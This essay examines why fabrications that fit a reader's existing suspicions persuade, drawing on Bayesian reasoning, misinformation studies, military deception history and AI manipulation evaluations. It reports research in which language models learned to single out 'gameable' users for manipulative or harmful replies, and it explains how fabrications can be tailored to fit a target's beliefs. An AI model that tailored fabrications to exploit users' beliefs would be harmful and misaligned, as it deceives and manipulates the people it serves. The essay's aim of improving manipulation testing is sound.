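# Fabrications That Fit What People Already Believe, and How to Test AI Persuasion for Them

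## Prior beliefs, fabrications and manipulation tests

A fabrication is a claim, document or piece of evidence that somebody invents to deceive. Suppose someone forges a memo in which the head of a small firm tells the bank to move company money into a private account, and leaves copies for two employees. Maria has noticed odd invoices for months and already suspects the boss of theft. Tom has worked with the boss for ten years and has never suspected theft. The memo may well convince Maria, while Tom is more likely to wonder who wrote it.

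If that is how deception generally works, a deceiver does best by finding out what people suspect and fabricating evidence for it. Forgers once had to do this by hand for each victim, but a language model can write a different memo for every reader at very little cost. People who test these models therefore have a reason to ask how much it matters whether a falsehood fits what its reader already believes.

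Maria's prior is her estimate, before she sees the memo, of how likely it is that the boss is stealing. Fit is how well a fabrication agrees with what its target already believes or suspects. A high prior doesn't guarantee a close fit. Maria has a high prior for theft, but she suspects false invoices, so a forged invoice would fit her beliefs better than a forged bank instruction.

### What the memo should do to a reader

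Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

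new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose Maria's prior probability that the boss is a thief is 40%. Her prior odds are then 40 to 60, or 2/3. Suppose she also thinks such a memo is six times as likely to turn up if the boss is a thief as if the boss is honest. Her new odds are 2/3 × 6 = 4, or four to one, so the memo has raised her probability from 40% to 80%.

Tom could give the memo exactly the same weight and, starting from a prior of 2%, still think theft unlikely at the end. So the two can finish far apart without either having reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) makes the general point that people who disagree about a hypothesis can agree on how strongly it predicts the evidence, in which case their remaining disagreement comes from their priors. But the memo's fit with Maria's suspicions might also make her look less hard at the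 letterhead and treat the memo as stronger evidence than Tom does, so that her likelihood ratio is higher as well as her prior. An experimenter who has recorded a reader's belief before and after can divide the new odds by the old to find the likelihood ratio the reader in effect used. Real people need not follow the rule, but it gives a benchmark for detecting when they depart from it.

The memo is a deception because Maria's likelihood ratio of six is wrong. A forger who wants to ruin the boss will write the memo whether or not the boss steals. The memo is then about as probable either way, so the true ratio is close to 1 and anyone's odds should barely change. Maria cannot see this because she does not know there is a forger.

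A high prior also leaves less room for movement, since someone who is already 95% sure can gain at most five percentage points, however good the forgery. For any given likelihood ratio, belief rises by the most percentage points among people between disbelief and conviction, who are roughly those who would say they suspect the claim is true.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, while persuasion relies on sound evidence. An estate agent who invents a rival bidder to hurry you into buying a damp house is manipulating you, whereas a friend who talks you out of it by showing you two surveyors' reports is persuading you. Many writers use "persuasion" for both and call the honest kind "rational persuasion".

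The boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that are difficult for each. A teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody, yet nagging is commonly considered manipulative. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate says nothing false, but philosophers dispute whether this is manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

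Fabrications are an easier case than most, including nagging, because forging a document to create a false belief is trickery. It is less clear that forgery bypasses anyone's reasoning. Maria weighed the evidence as she should have, given what she knew, and the forger relied on her doing so. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, suits her case better. On his account, the manipulator uses the target's ability to reason to stop her from responding properly to the reasons she actually has.

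Tests that look for outward signs of manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or fear or pressure to hurry, can miss a calm, specific, well-sourced forgery because it has none of them. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in conversations with language models, lists fabrication as a strategy separate from false urgency. It identifies fabrication when the model's reasoning contains no solid evidence or explicit source, but its reply gives the user specific false data, references or facts to support its position. Applying this rule requires access to the model's reasoning as well as its reply. A reader who sees only the reply would have to check the facts.

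### Tailoring and selection

There are several ways to match messages with suitable readers, and people use the terms for them inconsistently. Personalization, the broadest term, covers any use of information about a person to shape the message they get, even printing their name at the top of a letter. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* documents how its meaning varies between fields. In health communication, personalization can mean merely telling readers that the information is meant for them. In the design of persuasive software, it means supplying relevant content, such as giving arguments for eating fruit only to users who have said they eat none.

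Tailoring here means only changing the message to fit the target's beliefs. A window salesman who learns that one householder expects burglars and another blames draughts for her heating bills talks to the first about locks and the second about insulation. Selection means keeping the message the same and choosing targets whose beliefs it already fits. A salesman who has only a leaflet about locks can deliver it in streets where people worry about break-ins.

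Other fields make related distinctions. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* calls communication "targeted" when it aims to reach a subgroup with shared characteristics and "tailored" when it aims to reach specific individuals. Political campaigns usually combine the two. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) summarises micro-targeting as collecting personal data, using it to find groups who are likely to be susceptible to a message (selection), and sending them tailored messages (tailoring). *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) shows why a propagandist might want both. Selection avoids wasting advertisements on people who do not care about politics, and tailoring avoids sending people who do care a message that would influence them less than another would.

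An evaluator has to separate the effect of an audience's prior beliefs from the effect of the writing, because the two lead to different conclusions about a model. If a campaign sends a forged memo only to employees who already suspect their boss, and most of them believe it, the writer's skill may have had nothing to do with the result, since a clumsy memo might have convinced them just as well.

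Selection does not even require the deceiver to know who the promising targets are. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated fraud as a problem of sorting good prospects from bad. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing somebody who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

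d > C / (G + C).

If one person in a hundred would pay, a scammer profits only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times the loss from a failure. The opening email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply begins a long and laborious correspondence, which is wasted on people who later back out. An absurd story about West African millions puts these people off at the start and leaves the most gullible. On one website that catalogues such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds.

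Herley argues from an economic model and a tally of emails, and did not test different wordings on real recipients. The argument is also about gullibility in general, not about people who hold a particular suspicion. It does establish that a message that fails with nearly everybody can still be the right one for a fraudster, provided it works on the few and discourages the rest.

### A standard test and the people it may miss

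In most experiments on AI manipulation, a participant rates belief in a claim from 0 to 100, discusses it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates it again. A comparison group gives the same two ratings without talking to the model, usually reading a fixed text instead. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, followed this plan at Google DeepMind and left highly personalised techniques to future work.

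Evaluators use a comparison group because people's ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the model. People reconsider, answer a little differently the second time, or learn something from any text on the subject. Suppose the average rating rises from 40 to 55 among those who talked to the model and from 40 to 46 among those who did not. The evaluator attributes 15 − 6 = 9 points to the model. For scale, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment on trivia questions in which conversations with AI systems shifted beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people.

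Such a test measures how far a model can move an average stranger, but a fraudster has little interest in average strangers. The results could miss the fraudster's case in two places, which correspond to tailoring and selection.

The model may have no information about its targets. It then has to write the same message for Maria and Tom, so the test doesn't measure any persuasive effect it could have gained by fitting the falsehood to Maria's suspicions.

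An evaluator may also average over everybody, which can hide a large effect on a few people. In a firm of 1,000 people, 50 of whom suspect the boss, a forged memo might move each of those 50 by 40 points and everyone else by 1 point. The average movement would be (50 × 40 + 950 × 1) / 1,000, or just under 3 points. Reported alone, that average would make the forgery look weak, even though it would be very effective for someone who could pick out the 50.

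Models can learn for themselves which users to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. In one version, both kinds of user opened the conversation identically, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It often guessed wrong, but 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, against 20% with the others. In another version, the only difference between the two kinds was their favourite colour, and the model learned to use that. The models are now old and the users were artificial, but the experiment shows that when gameable users are scarce, the overall rate of harmful behaviour could be much lower than the rate those users experience.

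An evaluator can build a test that does give the model something to exploit. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) has a customer disclose a vulnerable situation to a shopping or advice assistant whose operator secretly wants the customer to make a particular choice. A matched message states the opposite of the vulnerability. The test measures whether the operator's goal raises the rate of exploitative replies more for the vulnerable customer than for the matched one, which isolates how the model uses what it has learned about the person. However, it doesn't measure whether anybody believes the replies, and being in a vulnerable situation is different from already suspecting something and lacking proof.

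None of this proves that the standard test misleads. A model that isn't told what Maria suspects can ask her questions, and it may find out over several turns. A random sample will contain some people like Maria, and the evaluator can use everyone's first ratings to identify them and analyze them separately, although there may be too few to say much. Fitting an argument to the reader may also add only a point or two to the effect of a strong generic one. Developers have begun to set risk thresholds for manipulation, as King (2026) reports of Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, so an error in either direction would have practical consequences.

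Whether a blind or averaged test misses the dangerous case is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which tailored messages beat generic ones, but also large studies that found little added value over strong generic prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the positive results at around 3 percentage points. The favourable studies in *Sensed but Not Told* matched messages to personality or values, or gave the model demographic facts about its opponent, and none of these records what a person already suspects about the claim at issue. Another study it cites is more relevant, because the effect of deceptive AI arguments varied with how the argument related to the participant's prior stance, though also with the participant's knowledge of the topic and involvement in it. To measure how much fit with prior beliefs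 matters, an experimenter would have to record people's beliefs first and then compare a falsehood made to fit those beliefs with an equally good one that was not.

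## Do people believe falsehoods more readily when they fit their views?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question with news headlines. Participants read and judge a series of true and false headlines, some favorable to Democrats and others to Republicans. The experimenters also ask participants which side they support, so they can compare how people judge news that suits their side with how they judge news that does not.

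*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 such experiments, all in the United States, covering 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. Participants judged about 68% of the headlines correctly, and they were more likely to call a headline true when it agreed with their politics.

### Telling true from false, and saying "true"

A person can believe a false headline because she is bad at telling true from false, or because she tends to answer "true" in general. Her accuracy score alone won't show which. Sultan and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory, which measures the two separately. Discrimination is the ability to tell true items from false ones, and response bias is the general tendency to answer "true" (or "false") whatever the item.

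Suppose a Democrat judges 200 headlines that favour her party and 200 that favour its opponents. Half the headlines in each set are true.

| Headlines | True ones she accepts | False ones she accepts | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour her party | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Favour its opponents | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

She tells true headlines from false ones equally well in both sets, accepting 40 more true ones than false ones in each. But she accepts twice as many false headlines in the set that fits her views, and rejects twice as many true ones in the other set.

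Real participants behaved much like this. In Sultan and colleagues' model, political agreement raised participants' readiness to say "true" by 0.29 on the model's scale (95% credible interval 0.22 to 0.37). It had no clear effect on their ability to tell true from false (estimate 0.1, interval −0.01 to 0.2).

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) reached the same result with a larger and more international collection of 67 articles and 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Pfänder and Altay measured scepticism by subtracting people's belief in false news from their doubt about true news. The Democrat in the example would score 40 − 20 = 20 points on her opponents' headlines and 20 − 40 = −20 on her own party's. In the 31 samples that varied whether the news fit people's politics, people were more sceptical by 0.78 standard deviations when it didn't, a large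 effect. They told true news from false about equally well in both cases.

Much of that difference came from people rejecting what they disliked. Their scepticism towards uncongenial news was 0.58, well above zero, while their scepticism towards congenial news was −0.20, not clearly different from zero. A forgery that fits people's views may therefore succeed partly because they don't resist it as they would an unwelcome one. To separate greater belief in welcome news from rejection of unwelcome news, experimenters would need headlines that neither side cares about, which Pfänder and Altay recommend adding.

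None of this shows that people weigh evidence unfairly when it fits their views. Like Maria and Tom, two readers can give a headline the same weight and still end far apart. If both give it a likelihood ratio of three, a reader who thought the claim 50% likely will now think it 75% likely, while one who started at 20% will reach only 43%. If an experimenter makes them choose, the first will answer "true" and the second "false". The experimenter, who knows only which party each supports, will record a response bias. Party is also a crude measure of what someone already believes about a claim, because a loyal Republican may have no opinion on whether a particular Democratic senator took a bribe.

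The pattern extends beyond party politics. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Nahon and colleagues compared people's readiness to accept statements for and against COVID-19 vaccines. The difference between the two was a better predictor of who would fall for misinformation than the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

### Does politics outweigh truth?

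Researchers agree that people believe news more readily when it fits their politics, but they disagree about how much this matters compared with whether the news is true. Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, reviewed the experiments done by then and concluded that "politics does not trump truth". People typically believed true headlines that went against their side much more than false headlines that favoured it. According to Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, the effect of truth in that review was more than four times the effect of politics.

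Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When Politics Trumps Truth*, found that political fit affected belief more than truth did. In 2020 they showed supporters and opponents of Donald Trump real and invented headlines, and asked how likely each was to be true, from 1 to 5. In their main sample, real headlines scored 0.51 points higher than fake ones, while headlines that suited the reader's view of Trump scored 1.17 points higher than those that did not. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of political fit was 2.2 times as large as that of truth. Participants rated fake headlines that suited their views as more likely to be true than real headlines that did not.

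Researchers disagree partly about what counts as partisan bias. Pennycook and Rand play down politics, in part because people are slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines fit their politics. In *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, Gawronski replied that partisan bias is a readiness to accept congenial news whether or not it is true, so the ability to tell true from false is the wrong measure of it. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled data from 14 studies, political agreement raised overall belief by about 0.70 standard deviations. That was the largest effect they reported, ahead of the 0.45 by which reflective people were better than unreflective ones at telling true from false. Gawronski seems right about this, and the readiness he describes is what matters to a forger. But his point does not settle how the effect of political agreement on belief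 compares with the effect of truth.

The choice of headlines probably explains much of the rest. The "effect of truth" in these experiments is the average rating of the true headlines minus the average rating of the false ones, so it depends on how implausible the false ones are. Replacing absurd false headlines with plausible ones would shrink the effect from very large to almost nothing, even with the same participants.

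Schwalbe and colleagues wrote some fake headlines to be clearly false but not outrageous, and others to be outlandish, such as a story that Trump had beaten a chess grandmaster. In the smaller sample on which they first explored their data, real headlines scored 0.84 points higher than the outlandish fakes but only 0.14 higher than the milder ones. Political agreement added 0.88 points among the outlandish fakes and 1.20 among the milder ones. Political agreement therefore had about the same effect as truth when the fakes were outlandish, and more than eight times the effect when they were milder.

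Most other researchers have taken their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Pfänder and Altay found three research teams that instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, with 10,170 American participants in total. Those participants were worse than the meta-analysis average at telling true headlines from false ones, and they leaned towards credulity rather than scepticism. Pfänder and Altay also excluded, with a few exceptions, experiments in which researchers had made up the false news. Their meta-analysis therefore contains very few falsehoods of the kind a forger produces, which are written to be believed.

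Headlines can't be the whole explanation, because even with the outlandish fakes, truth mattered only as much as politics, not four times as much. The Stanford researchers point out that they hid the news sources, which many earlier experimenters had shown, and disguised the study as research on memory and communication. Hiding the sources could well matter, since Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they could see the source.

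The date of the study by Schwalbe and colleagues may have mattered too, since they ran it during the 2020 election campaign and it concerned the candidate himself. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation* (2024) describes a study in which the economists Angelucci, Gutmann and Prat analysed news quizzes taken by 10,094 Americans, who earned a dollar for each correct answer. People accepted stories that flattered their own party more often than stories that damaged it. The gap was 7 percentage points in ordinary times and 17 just before the 2020 election.

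How much political fit affects belief, compared with truth, probably varies too much for a general answer, since it depends on the fake headlines used, the sources shown and the political season. The milder invented headlines are a better guide to what a capable fabricator could do. A fabricator chooses which falsehoods to tell and has no reason to choose absurd ones, unless the aim is to put off everyone but the gullible, as it is for Herley's scammers.

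### Remembering events that never happened

People sometimes not only accept an invented story but report remembering it. In *False memories of fabricated political events*, Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) asked 5,269 people about three real political events and one of five invented ones, each with a photograph that seemed to show it. About half the participants falsely remembered the invented event they were asked about.

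The participants were readers of the online magazine *Slate*, which had doctored the pictures. One picture showed Barack Obama shaking hands with the Iranian president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Remember When?*, 26% of readers recalled seeing that handshake, and 15% recalled Senator Joe Lieberman voting to convict Bill Clinton at the impeachment trial. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember the handshake, while liberals were more likely to remember George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball star after Hurricane Katrina.

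Murphy and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study in the week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. They showed 3,140 people six news stories about the campaign, two of them made up, and almost half reported remembering at least one of the made-up stories. Both supporters and opponents of legal abortion were more likely to "remember" an invented scandal if it was about the other side's campaign.

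*False memories for true and false vaccination information* describes two later experiments that used headlines about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants more often reported remembering an invented headline if it matched their opinion of the vaccines. In the planned analysis, this effect appeared only for headlines in favour of vaccination, probably because few participants opposed it. A simpler test that combined the groups showed the effect clearly.

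These researchers explain the effect by source monitoring, the process by which people work out whether they experienced something or imagined it. A picture of the handshake brings an image to mind. A conservative who thinks Obama was soft on Iran finds the image plausible, and may take that as a sign of having seen the event on the news. On this account, fit affects how people interpret what comes to mind, and need not make them store congenial news any better. Consistent with this, when Schwalbe and colleagues later asked participants to recall the headlines they had read, people listed about as many uncongenial ones as congenial ones (0.79 and 0.84 on average).

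Ticking a box marked "I remember" is easy, and some participants were surely guessing. Still, a false memory would be especially useful to a deceiver, because it seems to the target like independent confirmation. If Maria comes to "remember" seeing the boss at the bank that week, she will count that memory as evidence that the forged memo is genuine.

### Why agreement helps

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because you want it to be true. If it explains the effect, people's judgments should become less partisan when they have a reason to be accurate, and to some extent they do. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, motivating participants to be accurate reduced partisan bias by improving their judgments of true headlines, but not of false ones. Nieman Lab also cites a 2015 experiment on the economy's record under past presidents, in which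 paying people 17 cents for each correct answer cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half.

However, paying people for accurate answers may change what they report without changing how they reason. Some people give answers that flatter their party without believing them, and payment can stop them from doing this. An experimenter who asks for ratings without paying for accuracy could count those answers as beliefs.

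Other evidence on motivation is mixed. Sultan and colleagues found that political agreement had a somewhat larger effect on people who scored well on tests of analytical thinking, as one would expect if clever people use their ability to defend their side. They advise caution because the effect is modest and other large studies have not found it. Gawronski, Ng and Luke ran four experiments with 2,423 Americans, and Gawronski told Dolan (2023, *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests*) that they had found "very little evidence" of motivated reasoning. He blamed overconfidence instead, because participants who rated themselves best at spotting fake news were also the most partisan in judging it.

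A reader can favor claims that fit her views without wanting them to be true, because she compares each new claim with what she already believes and doubts it if the two clash. Democrats and Republicans follow different news and hold different factual beliefs, so they find different headlines plausible. Pennycook and Rand report that the apparent effect of politics usually shrinks greatly or disappears once researchers account for people's prior factual beliefs. If so, a deceiver would gain more from knowing what a target thinks about her boss than from knowing how she votes. But those prior beliefs could have come from earlier wishful thinking, and most experiments cannot rule that out. Pennycook and Rand call for experiments that directly change people's factual beliefs or their motives.

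Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, tested the two explanations against each other by measuring 15 personality traits in two studies, one on politics and one on vaccines. If people defend cherished beliefs to feel good, the bias should be weaker in people with high self-esteem and stronger in anxious people. If the bias comes from strong priors, it should be weaker in people who readily admit that they may be wrong. The bias towards one's own side did a lot to explain who accepted misinformation, but none of the traits reliably predicted the bias, so neither explanation gained much support.

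Familiarity may also contribute, because people process a statement more easily if they have met it before and tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. In the six experiments that asked about familiarity, Sultan and colleagues found that it raised the readiness to say "true" by 1.03, compared with 0.29 for political agreement. The two figures come from separate models, and participants might call a headline familiar because they believe it. The researchers nevertheless warn that the effect of politics could be partly or wholly due to familiarity, since people see more news that suits their side.

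Schwalbe and colleagues' experiment limits how much of the effect familiarity can explain. They invented the fake headlines, so nobody had seen them before, yet political agreement still raised ratings of the fakes by about 1.07 points in the main sample. Participants can only have been familiar with the general theme, but a fabricator can exploit that familiarity by writing a new story that sounds like many old ones.

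### Trust inferred from agreement

Readers may also use a source's claims to judge the source. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modelled this in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). A reader who cannot check a newspaper directly will reasonably think better of it when it reports what she already considers likely. Newspapers then have a reason to slant their news towards their readers' beliefs, even if every reader wants only the truth.

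For example, Anna and Ben might come across a website neither has seen before. Each thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it is reliable, meaning that it always reports the truth. Otherwise, it asserts or denies claims at random, with equal probability. The website asserts that the town council has hidden a report on pollution. Anna's prior probability for this claim is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2.

If the website is reliable, it will assert the claim only if the claim is true, so Anna gives that a probability of 0.8. If it reports at random, the probability is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, her trust in the website becomes

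(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62.

For Ben the same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29.

They began with equal trust, read the same sentence, and now disagree about the website. Next it asserts something on another matter, that the mayor owns shares in the bus company. Let t be a reader's trust. If the claim is true, the website asserts it with probability t + (1 − t)/2, and if it is false, with probability (1 − t)/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore

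(1 + t) / (1 − t),

which is 4.2 for Anna and 1.8 for Ben. If both had thought the claim about the mayor 50% likely, Anna would now put it at 81% and Ben at 64%.

The claim about the council worked differently. Both readers' trust in the website was 0.5 when they read it, so it had a likelihood ratio of 3 for each. It took Anna from 80% to 92% and Ben from 20% to 43%. Anna, whose views it fit, moved less than Ben, much as deceptive AI arguments in one experiment moved opponents more. But the claim also raised Anna's trust in the website, which a deceiver could then use to persuade her of a claim she had no opinion about.

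All this depends on Anna not suspecting that the website adapts its claims to her. If she thought an unreliable website would always tell her what she already believed, she would expect it to assert the claim about the council. Its agreement with her would then be no evidence of reliability, and her trust would fall to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50) ≈ 0.44. Tailoring is much easier to hide when a language model writes to each person separately than when a newspaper slants its news in front of all its readers.

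There is some direct evidence that people reason in this way. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* summarises an experiment in which Bauer and Clemm von Hohenberg gave participants false information that agreed with their beliefs. The participants were then more likely to trust news from the same source. This result and the calculation both imply that an experiment with a single message could miss part of what a falsehood gains by fitting people's beliefs, because that part comes with the source's next message.

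### Do welcome falsehoods change anything?

Some researchers accept most of these findings but doubt that they matter. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people check what they hear against what they already believe, and are hard to fool about anything that matters to them. In his view, people easily accept falsehoods that fit their beliefs, but because these falsehoods fit, they don't change those beliefs much and often just justify what people already wanted to do. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi made a similar case in *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), pointing out that most people who consume false news were already disposed to accept it.

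Data on exposure give this view some support. In *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) cite several studies that found fake news spread less widely than feared. Pennycook and Rand think it is too early to conclude that exposure is minimal, because the data cover what people share and click on but not what they only read while scrolling.

The objection is strongest for people who are already convinced, since their belief can't rise much and they would probably do nothing different after seeing the forged memo. But a falsehood can also appeal to people who only suspect it is true. The memo raised Maria's belief from 40% to 80%, which could easily be enough to make her call the police instead of just complaining about her boss. Headline experiments group people by party, so their averages combine people who are convinced with people who only have suspicions.

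Schwalbe and colleagues also tested whether fake headlines change opinions. They randomly assigned some participants to read only real headlines and others to read a mixture of real and fake ones. In the exploratory sample, those who had seen the fakes reported more extreme views of Trump afterwards, by 0.21 standard deviations. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.42 and the researchers had tried many analyses on that sample. But it does suggest that a few invented headlines can slightly shift a broad opinion, even among people who had taken a side on Trump years before.

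The best reply to Mercier and Altay combines the position of people like Maria with the effect on trust. Their objection is about how much a falsehood changes belief in the claim it makes, and that change may well be small for people who nearly believed the claim already. Anna's belief that the council had hidden a report rose by only 12 points. But she then gave the website's next claim more than twice as much weight as Ben did, and a deceiver could choose what that claim is.

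## How forgers, fraudsters and military deceivers used what victims expected

Military records are better than experiments with headlines for showing that people acted on a falsehood. The experiments can show that a falsehood changed a rating, but they seldom show that anyone acted on it. A general who believes a false story moves troops accordingly, and historians can often read both sides' files after the war. The American researcher Barton Whaley collected cases of surprise and deception in wars from 1914 onwards. His collection is the basis of the best available count of how often deceivers exploited what their enemies already believed.

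That count appeared in a 1980 analysis for the CIA, which covered 232 military engagements. In *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, Bruce (2020) recalls that the agency's research office had no experts on deception and hired consultants, who drew up ten maxims from past cases. One maxim, Magruder's principle, is that strengthening a belief the enemy already holds is generally easier than changing it. In 1862, the Confederate general John Magruder marched a small force back and forth in front of a much larger Union army, whose commander already tended to think he was outnumbered.

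The analysts compared 131 deceptions:

| Deception | Cases | Enemy surprised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited what the enemy already believed | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Did not | 21 | 17 | 81% |

### Calais and Normandy

The best-known example is the Allied invasion of France in June 1944. Hitler and nearly all his senior military advisers expected the Allies to land in the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies knew this because they were reading German coded messages, which gave their deception planners a record of what the Germans believed.

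*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) describes the resulting plan, Fortitude South. The Allies simulated an army in south-east England and arranged agents' reports, rumours and bombing raids that all pointed to Calais. They presented Normandy as only a preliminary to a much larger invasion. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landings, waiting for the larger attack.

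Bayes' rule shows why the Germans could still believe the story after the landings. Suppose a German commander thinks it 80% likely that the main attack will come at Calais. Suppose also that a big landing in Normandy would normally be ten times as probable if the main target were Normandy as it would be if the target were Calais. The landing would cut his odds on Calais from 4:1 to 4:10, a probability of about 29%. But if the Allies have already led him to expect a diversion in Normandy before the attack on Calais, the landing is about equally probable either way. He then discounts what would have been the best evidence against his belief, and stays at 80%.

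The Germans were not completely convinced. Hitler and most of his generals kept considering other landing sites, and they spread their forces from Belgium to Cherbourg, with a concentration at Calais. Daniel and Herbig distinguish deceptions that mislead, by making one wrong answer look right, from those that only increase ambiguity, by making several answers look possible. They put Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way from utter confusion to firm belief in the wrong answer.

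A deception meant to increase ambiguity can match the victim's expectations much less closely. Before D-Day the Allies also pretended to threaten Scandinavia, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans only had to find these invasions too plausible and too dangerous to ignore, even if they thought each one unlikely. The threats helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans when the army needed them in France.

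### Why expectations survive contrary evidence

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, tried to explain Magruder's principle using experimental psychology in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981). He starts from the finding that expectations influence perception most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it nearly always is in intelligence work. The evidence also arrives gradually, so an analyst can reconcile each new report with what she already thinks, and no single report is strong enough to make her start again. Once she has put her view in writing, she and her organisation have an interest in defending it.

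A deceiver who goes along with the target's expectations can therefore succeed despite mistakes. The target will probably miss some planted clues and misread others, but this does little harm if he was already inclined to believe the false story. Leaks also do less damage, because he explains them away. Heuer's most extreme example is a German spy whom the British had caught and turned. The British decided to reveal this to the Germans through his behavior, so that the Germans would trust other British-controlled agents more. However blatantly he behaved, the Germans would not believe that he had changed sides.

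Being suspicious may not help the target. Heuer argues that an analyst alert to deception will reject the reports that look false to her, and these will mostly be the ones that contradict what she expects. If the deceiver has been reinforcing her expectations, the reports she rejects are the true ones.

Whaley found ten cases in which one side's detailed attack plans reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of fabricated plans and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten cases are very few, but the recipients judged only one correctly, when guessing would have averaged five. One likely reason is that the fabricators wrote their plans to be believable to the enemy, which was not a concern for people planning to win a real battle.

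Deceivers can also create the expectations they exploit. At a 1972 seminar for American military planners, Davis and Grabo, in *Deception*, described how the Soviet Union covered its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 by announcing military exercises. Many American analysts believed the announcements because, in their experience, earlier ones had always been accurate. Some still referred to the exercises as real in reports written after the invasion. Anna's trust in the website grew because it told her what she already thought. These analysts had a much better reason for trust, a record of true statements, but it still left them open to the first false one.

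False alarms can have a similar effect. In Whaley's earlier data, false alarms preceded 17 of 102 surprises, but only 3 of 61 operations that surprised nobody. In at least five of the 17, the early warnings were correct when the source sent them, but the attacker then postponed the attack, so the source had lost credibility by the time the final warning came.

Heuer's account is plausible, but most of his evidence comes from laboratory studies of judgement in which nobody was trying to deceive an enemy. He acknowledges that it is hard to show that a historical mistake was mainly due to a particular mental habit. He relies on Whaley's cases for evidence that deception is more successful when it fits what the victim expects.

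### How much the military count shows

Deceptions that exploited the enemy's beliefs worked 96% of the time, but those that did not still worked 81% of the time, which makes the 96% less impressive. However, the failure rate was about five times as high among deceptions that did not exploit beliefs (19% against 4%). If exploiting beliefs made no difference, at least half of the eight failures would fall in that smaller group by chance only about 2% of the time.

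But that calculation depends on the analysts having sorted the cases correctly, and they knew how each had ended when they sorted them. They could easily conclude that a failed deception hadn't matched what the enemy believed, and a historian can usually find some earlier belief that a successful one matched. A few such errors would be enough to produce the result. If three of the four failures in the smaller group belonged in the larger one, the success rates would be 106 out of 113 and 17 out of 18, or 94% in both.

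Some of the 106 surprises the analysts counted would also presumably have happened without any deception, because the victim was already mistaken. A general who wrongly expects an attack at Calais will be surprised by one in Normandy even if nobody has lied to him. To measure what the fabrications added, the analysts would need to compare these cases with ones in which the enemy was equally mistaken but the attacker did nothing to encourage the mistake, and the table includes no such cases.

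Surprise also does not show that the deceiver gained anything. Daniel and Herbig list three aims of deception: to influence what the target believes, to influence what he does, and to benefit from what he does. They complain that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first. Fortitude South achieved the third, since divisions that could have fought in Normandy did not.

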